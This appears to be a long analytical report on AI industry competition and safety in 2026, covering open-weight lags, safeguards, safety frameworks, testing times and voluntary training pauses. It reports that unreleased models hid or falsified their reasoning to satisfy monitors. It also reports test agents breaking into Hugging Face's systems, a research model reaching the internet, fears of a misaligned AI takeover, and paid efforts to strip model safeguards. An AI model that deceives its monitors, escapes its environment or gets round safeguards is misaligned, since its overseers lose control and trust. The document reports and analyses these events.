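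The table lists results from CAISI, Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), latest first. It draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a second CAISI assessment, which covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2. "Cyber" means finding and exploiting security flaws.

| Date | Tester | Models | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
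| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Assembling furniture, from photos | About 7 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields | About 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | Many benchmarks | 4 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
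| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | Many benchmarks | 3 |

The gap shows no clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the overall gap had widened slightly. The four-month figure may slightly understate the gap, because open-weight models were 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace.

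Followers look best on tests they choose. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier, but on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it was eight months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, and questions from those tests can end up in the model's training data.

A follower can catch up in some skills while still trailing in others, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that it had beaten models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, British and American government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the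 best American models. In 41 tests of writing exploits, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

The Decoder took these results as evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models. That is plausible, since American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so a distiller would have few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into cyber training.

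The newest comparison comes from Amazon, which released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 per cent of Amazon's unpublished coding tasks, Ergo 65 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 59 per cent. Ergo cost $1.41 per task, about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. The order reversed on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, with Kimi on 78 per cent, Ergo on 74 and Opus 5.5 on 71.

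Ergo also beat GPT-5.5, which came out in April, on Amazon's tasks, so it is less than about seven months behind OpenAI on this test. On Amazon's longest tasks it was much further behind Claude Fable 5.2, which solved 73 per cent, while Ergo solved 21 per cent and Kimi 13 per cent. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, expects these models to stay close to closed ones in coding but to remain behind closed models that can do new kinds of work. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, so Ergo is poor evidence of what a developer with little compute can build, though it gives every such developer a better place to start.

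These lags are shorter than falling costs alone can explain. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With a tenth of the leader's budget and a sixfold yearly fall in cost, a follower should be about 15 months behind, but most measured lags are between four and eight months. To explain the difference, copying and distillation would have to cut the follower's costs another three- to fivefold, which is close to Epoch AI's guess for distillation. The agreement is only rough, because the yearly fall in cost is uncertain and may already include some gains from distillation.

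Chip rents also matter more for short lags than the first example suggested. Five extra months is a small addition to a delay of two and a half years, but it would roughly double a lag of five months. A follower could avoid some of the extra delay by raising more money, and the leaders would face higher rents too.

### How useful a few months are

The lag gives society time to prepare for an ability before anyone can download a model that has it. It does not delay powerful AI at the leading developers, which have to finish their own safety work before it arrives. A leader could pause for a few months without open-weight models overtaking it, but its closest rival could pass it within weeks.

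Six months of safety research would cut the hazard by 40 per cent at the rate of learning that Gan assumes, but no one has measured how much safety a real developer gains in that time.

The evidence is better on defences against cyberattacks. AISI describes the lag as a short window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. Fixing them is not enough if users get the repaired software late. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For flaws like these, defenders have only the days or weeks between publishing a fix and delivering it, however far behind the attacker's model is.

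After GLM-5.3's launch, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which sells competing closed models, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's failure to take full control in any exploit test. Test networks are also easier targets than well-defended companies because nobody is defending them. Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems.

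Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and his co-authors point out that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed. In that case, a developer with a lead of several months could warn people of the danger but not give them a way to stop it.

### Do followers inherit the leaders' safeguards?

A follower can copy the safety methods that leaders publish, along with their other ideas. But much of the protection around a closed model is outside the model, in systems that watch for misuse, block dangerous answers and ban accounts. A follower that distills the model does not get those systems, and it tends to collect answers about coding and reasoning rather than examples of refusal. Anthropic thinks that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

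Tests of finished models mostly support this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks but refused none of the potentially harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it on cyber tasks. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. AISI also found that the safeguards of recent open models hardly hindered its cyber tests.

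CAISI (2026) reported more mixed results for GLM-5.2. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to hijack it or talk it out of its rules. Safeguards therefore depend partly on how much effort a follower makes, and it can make that effort while still behind. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

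Once a model's parameters are public, anyone who runs it on their own computers can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those companies can repair their models after release.

All these tests concern people misusing a model. They do not show whether a follower's model would pursue aims of its own, which is the greater worry with powerful AI. If it would, the follower might need alignment and monitoring methods that the leaders have not published or that nobody has developed yet. It would have had several months to learn from the leaders' mistakes, if the leaders had made them public.

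## Whether commercial pressure has weakened safety practice

Leading developers differ in how much care they take, just as followers do. A critic who blames competition for a leader's weak safeguards needs evidence that the company changed its practices after a rival acted, and must rule out other explanations, such as cheaper testing or better knowledge of which tests matter. Such evidence is scarce because outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish.

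### Testing time

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. Staff planned the launch party before they knew the results. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege in a lawsuit that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. If the family proves its claim about the launch date, GPT-4o will be one of the few cases involving both a rival's move and shortened testing. A week of testing may still have been enough, since OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk in every category except persuasion, but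 those ratings came from the hurried tests.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI attributed the shorter testing times to automated tests.

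Automation is a serious alternative explanation. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted automated tests, backed by in-depth reviews, that could keep up with more frequent updates. A small update also needs less testing than a new model, because most of the earlier results still hold. But automated tests mostly find the problems their designers thought to look for, and competition is part of the reason updates come so quickly. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, so a six-month test of GPT-5.5 would have ended after customers had its successor.

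The best recent figures come from a survey of developers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI answered that the longest continuous access it had given an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. This figure can't show whether testing times have recovered since 2025, because the earlier complaint was about the shortest times. The access was generous in that testers could use a version of the model without its trained refusals and read its reasoning if they needed to.

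Governments can also lengthen testing. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first so that it could assess the model's abilities. The limited preview began on 26 June, 13 days before the public launch.

Other survey answers were less reassuring. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many of its own teams were already using it. OpenAI had also trained an open-weight model to be good at dangerous tasks, to see how far an attacker could push it, but had not done the same with GPT-5.5. Its reason was that outsiders cannot freely retrain GPT-5.5, so a version without refusals is a fair test of misuse. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests and had not mentioned them in the model's published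 summary.

OpenAI's safety tests were much shorter for o3 than for GPT-4, and competition probably contributed. Nobody outside the company can tell how far automation made up for the lost time.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

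The test of overall risk gets easier to pass as rivals behave worse, because once one dangerous system is available to everyone, a second may add little to the total. OpenAI's managers make this judgement themselves and can overrule the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants them to give up. Fortune (2025) reported another criticism of the same revision, that OpenAI no longer had to test whether its models could spread disinformation.

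Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote such clauses before OpenAI did. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought the problem applied to "all the developers".

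In these clauses, companies acknowledge that competition could make them less careful. But the clauses only permit a company to relax its safety practice, and the practice doesn't change until the company uses that permission.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed a commitment to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out levels of capability and the protections each level required. If Anthropic could not provide those protections, it had to pause.

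The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. In the new policy, the company argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor.

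Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this argument, but in Gan's model, a developer that holds back alone still reduces the danger somewhat. Anthropic's argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the rivals that would overtake it, a condition that neither model includes.

Anthropic had other reasons besides competition. It explained that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. Blaming rivals is also more flattering than admitting that a pause would cost too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the Wall Street Journal oversimplified the decision by attributing it to competitive pressure, but was not wrong. He reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its word.

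Anthropic has kept a conditional promise to delay development. According to Time, it would do so if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Making a delay depend on a lead fits *Racing to the precipice*, where a larger lead lets a developer be safer. But public leads in 2026 sometimes lasted only days, so Anthropic may rarely have to delay.

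In exchange, Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency and accountability. The policy now provides for regular risk reports and sets rules for publishing them and having outsiders review them. These are real improvements, but reporting on risks does not by itself stop a training run.

Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself named competition as the reason. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. It is less clear that safety practice got worse. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it would have paused under the old rules, and it delayed and held back models in 2026 under the new ones.

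### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. In 2025 several did so late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its first model card three weeks later, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to report on all significant new models. Google said the early release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry, but she did not give competition as the reason for the missing report.

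OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible and reckless. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI published a model card in August.

These cases are weak evidence that the companies tested less, since a company can run its tests and publish the results late. They are better evidence that these companies put releasing on time ahead of publishing. Finishing the report before release would have taken a company as large as Google little money or staff time, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain the delay.

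Disclosure has since improved, largely because of the law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. OpenAI explained in a separate governance framework how its practices fit the California act and the European Union's code of practice for AI. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Competition was as strong as ever in 2026, so a rule that applies to every rival seems able to reverse a decline in disclosure.

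Safety practice still has gaps. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any authority if a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Outside testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests. METR, which published such results, reported that OpenAI's edits had not changed its conclusions.

### Staff who left, and the compute they were promised

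Employees can see practices that outsiders can't. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left in April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached AGI.

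Steven Adler, who left OpenAI at the end of 2024, blamed competition most directly. He described a bad equilibrium in which even a developer that wants to be responsible has to speed up, because others can cut corners to catch up. However, he was giving his view of the whole industry and did not describe any test that OpenAI had skipped because of a rival.

Fear of losing money may have discouraged such complaints. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements under which former employees who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the threat, and Altman said he was embarrassed by it. The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

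In July 2023, before Leike's complaint about compute, OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to the superalignment team over four years. The team received only 1 to 2 per cent, according to Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024.

The comparison depends on what the smaller figure is a percentage of. OpenAI's compute later grew about seventeenfold in two years, which would make a fifth of the original amount 1.2 per cent of the new total. But growth can't explain most of the gap, because the team lasted less than a year. OpenAI had plenty of money, so using the chips elsewhere was a choice. OpenAI probably made that choice partly to compete, though nobody has published a record of who decided or why.

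Companies have published little since then that would allow a better comparison. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams but gave no numbers, and Z.ai reported more than ten people. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, promised in March 2026 to spend at least $1 billion within a year, with protecting society from AI's dangers as one of its main areas. Even if the full $1 billion went to safety, it would equal 2 per cent of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

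The most recent complaints come from current employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said the companies' best unreleased models are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard or impossible to control in some internal tests. They said some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

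An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

These employees were worried about a choice their executives had not yet made. The models were still unreleased in November, so the report is evidence of caution as well as danger. Two dozen anonymous sources may not represent two companies with thousands of staff. But many employees own shares that would lose value if releases stopped, which makes their warnings more credible.

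Keeping the best models for internal use, as some insiders want, would not remove the danger. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the survey answer about outside testing suggests why. If staff use a model widely before outsiders finish testing it, the model could work against its developer long before any customer sees it.

### Which customers pay for safety

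Competition can make companies safer when customers want safety. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, compares four markets. The table summarises its analysis.

| Who uses the AI | How much they want safety | What weakens the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | A lot, especially in regulated industries | Buyers find it hard to compare how safe models are |
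| Consumers | Little beyond their own protection | They don't bear most of the harm to society |
| Governments | Most of all, especially for military use | They may press a developer to remove safeguards |
| The developer itself | Depends on its managers | Outsiders can't see what happens |

Most people in the industry expect businesses to become AI developers' biggest source of revenue, which CNAS considers a good sign. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI expects them to provide about 40 per cent of its own by 2030. A bank that puts an AI agent in charge of payments wants to know that the agent will follow instructions, and it has security staff who can notice when the agent does not.

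But a bank mainly pays for protection against its own losses. It has little reason to pay for months of research into whether a future model might deceive its developer, and may not be able to tell which developer did it. Model cards follow no common format, and developers write them mostly for other AI experts. CNAS warns that businesses may therefore buy riskier AI than they want, or none at all. In the survey it cites, only 18 per cent of American businesses were using AI for any purpose.

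Carmakers had a similar problem. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for $9 as part of a safety campaign, but gained no advantage over its rivals. Henry Ford II is said to have complained about McNamara, the executive behind the campaign, that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use it, and the brand eventually became famous for safety. Arbel takes this as evidence that safety can sell, but Volvo's reputation took time to build, and drivers could see the belt. He also points out that an AI developer that publishes a new safety method pays the whole cost, while its competitors use the method for free.

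Liability could make developers pay for harm that their customers ignore. American law on AI accidents is still unsettled, although CNAS thinks the law protecting websites from responsibility for their users' posts probably does not cover text that an AI model writes. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general policies because they can't estimate the risk. An uninsured company has more reason to avoid accidents, but no insurer checks its precautions.

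Damages so far have been small for companies of this size. The Future of Life Institute mentions a jury's $375 million finding against Meta over children's safety, which is less than three days of revenue at OpenAI's November 2026 rate. A company also cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the risk is a catastrophe that would cost many trillions of dollars.

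Commercial demand therefore gives developers little reason to take precautions during training and internal use, and those precautions matter most if the danger is a model that escapes its developer's control.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes a company can use competition to spread good practice, which he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this works in recruitment. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit were attracted by something responsible the company did. When one of them accepts, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can adopt safety methods that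 Anthropic publishes.

A developer that neglects safety can lose people to a direct competitor. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Because top researchers are scarce and very expensive, this risk plausibly gives a company a reason to look after its safety staff even if its customers do not care about safety.

Competition for recruits and political pressure may both have encouraged AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Britain requested safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Amodei's account of recruitment is his own recollection, and nobody has separated the effect of recruitment from that of political pressure.

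If other companies follow Anthropic when it raises its safety standards, they may also follow when it lowers them. Clauses that make a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do appeared at Anthropic in October 2024, at Google DeepMind in February 2025 and at OpenAI in April 2025. That order does not prove copying, since all three faced the same competitors. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

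Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly that Anthropic, by building frontier models to gain influence, pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety race makes up for the race to superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Amodei also writes that a company can still lead by example from behind, though less powerfully, which Mowshowitz counts against the need to be in front.

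Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the recruits. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that did not really affect their decision, which gives the rejected company a false idea of what researchers want. Mowshowitz thinks the results are usually good anyway.

At the rate of safety learning Gan assumes, if Anthropic's presence brought powerful AI forward by six months, its example would have to make the whole industry's AI 40 per cent less hazardous just to make up for the lost time. If it brought powerful AI forward by one month, about 8 per cent would be enough. Nobody has measured either the acceleration or Anthropic's influence on the industry.

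### Different choices under the same pressure

If competition alone decided how careful companies are, companies in the same market would be about equally careful. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison. Seven reviewers considered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, and graded the companies against fixed standards. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (a fail) to 4 (an A). The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). "Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for keeping control of very powerful AI.

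| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
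| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the seven companies with two scores improved over the year, while xAI's score fell by almost half. Measured from the winter 2025 edition instead, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Most of the changes are small. With five reviewers in each area, one who graded a full letter more generously would raise a company's overall score by 0.2.

The index is a better measure of what companies disclose than of what they do. The institute cannot verify the companies' statements, only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The reviewers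 strongly criticised the weaker pledges, but the scores still do not support a claim that safety practice got worse across the industry.

A direct test of safeguards found wide differences between companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of making four frontier models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers could do this with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not succeed with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that at least one competitor already used.

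Google and xAI could therefore have done better with methods that already worked for their closest rivals. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, could also afford them. Falling behind does not explain the pattern in the ratings either. xAI and Meta both had less compute than the three leaders, but xAI's score fell while Meta's rose after a change in leadership. Competition puts pressure on all these companies, but their managers still have considerable choice in how to respond.

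## Whether developers can slow down, alone or together

Of the choices open to those managers, slowing down sets their companies back the most, because their rivals keep going. A company may want the whole industry to move more slowly and still expect to lose by slowing alone, which economists call a collective action problem. Events in the autumn of 2026 tested how serious that problem is. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training, and the heads of four leading American developers said the industry should slow down.

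### What cooperation depends on

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make a developer more likely to cooperate on safety:

- it trusts the others to cooperate;
- it gains a lot if everyone cooperates;
- it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't;
- it gains little by taking advantage of the others' restraint;
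- it loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

A small example with invented payoffs shows how these fit together. Suppose that a developer gets 10 if it and its rival both slow down, 8 if it races while the rival slows down, 4 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is the better choice when:

10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 4 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 0.6

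The developer therefore needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will slow down. If the payoff for slowing down alone were 3 instead of 1, it would need to be only 33 per cent sure. But if the payoff for racing against a slow rival were 11 instead of 8, racing would be the better choice even if the rival were certain to slow down. Audits can raise *p*, and a short pause loses less than a long one if nobody follows. A law that binds every developer removes the option of racing.

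### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down first. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities in its upcoming model and was holding back work on it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

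OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August measures to the early evidence about Astra and to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The company used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring of models' reasoning. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

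According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has built a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

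Both pauses followed an incident or an alarming test result inside the company. A developer whose models have got out of a test environment has to repair it whatever its rivals do, so these pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than they appear. But they do show that a company in a close race can stop its most important training for 11 days and then continue competing.

OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman had already said he expected the shift towards safety to involve some sacrifice. He thought it worthwhile because people needed to trust American companies to develop AI responsibly.

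Neither page puts a figure on the cost. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's compute costs about $1.5 billion every 11 days, which is a rough upper limit on the value of the chip time that the second pause could have wasted. The real waste was probably far smaller, because chips not training a model can serve customers, and OpenAI was short of chips for that. In early September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much compute, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

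### Anthropic's delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and security for the model's parameters first. This makes the delay a clearer test of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses.

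Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier in the year. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters had improved, and limited its own staff's use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), staff will use the six weeks to fix security flaws, set up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, clean the training data and replace outside suppliers' software with their own.

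The real delay is shorter than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects this to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. The delay could be shorter still if the gap suited the company anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would spend the time on later training of those models. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this, but the transfer of 100 engineers is harder to explain as part of the normal cycle.

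Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The week before, they had fallen below their offer price of $83, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price. Still, the rise gives managers some reason to doubt that shareholders would sell at the first mention of a delay.

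### What rivals did in the meantime

Anthropic did not slow its releases while OpenAI was pausing. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data at Anthropic's invitation, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of this speedup to help from AI, so the speedup was probably not a response to OpenAI's pauses.

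OpenAI does not seem to have lost customers through its pauses either. Astra had reached the market by 11 September, about five weeks after OpenAI first slowed work on it, and was popular enough to cause the shortage of chips. Mowshowitz thought enthusiasm for Astra was one reason for Anthropic's slower third quarter. A developer can keep selling its existing products while it pauses training, so any loss comes later, when the next model is late. But GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in mid-November and roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The pauses had not left OpenAI visibly behind, though it might have been ahead without them.

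Anthropic's delay was still running in early December, so its effect on customers will not be visible until well into 2027. Delays at Google, Meta and xAI during 2026 reportedly had other causes, so they provide little evidence about pacing. No developer clearly matched or benefited from a rival's pause. Pauses of a few weeks may be too short to show how a rival would respond to a longer one.

### What the companies propose

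On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also said the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do, and he feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

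Amodei thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Now researchers have plenty to study, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of its own employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
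3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours. Altman had already talked to his staff about the idea of a joint voluntary pause. He also told Fortune that the industry should put egos and competition aside, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). On 23 September, three days into OpenAI's second pause, he told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

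OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published two days before the speech, calls for international standards on testing and incident reporting. But it also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI wants to use that system to work on alignment, though it would also speed up capability research.

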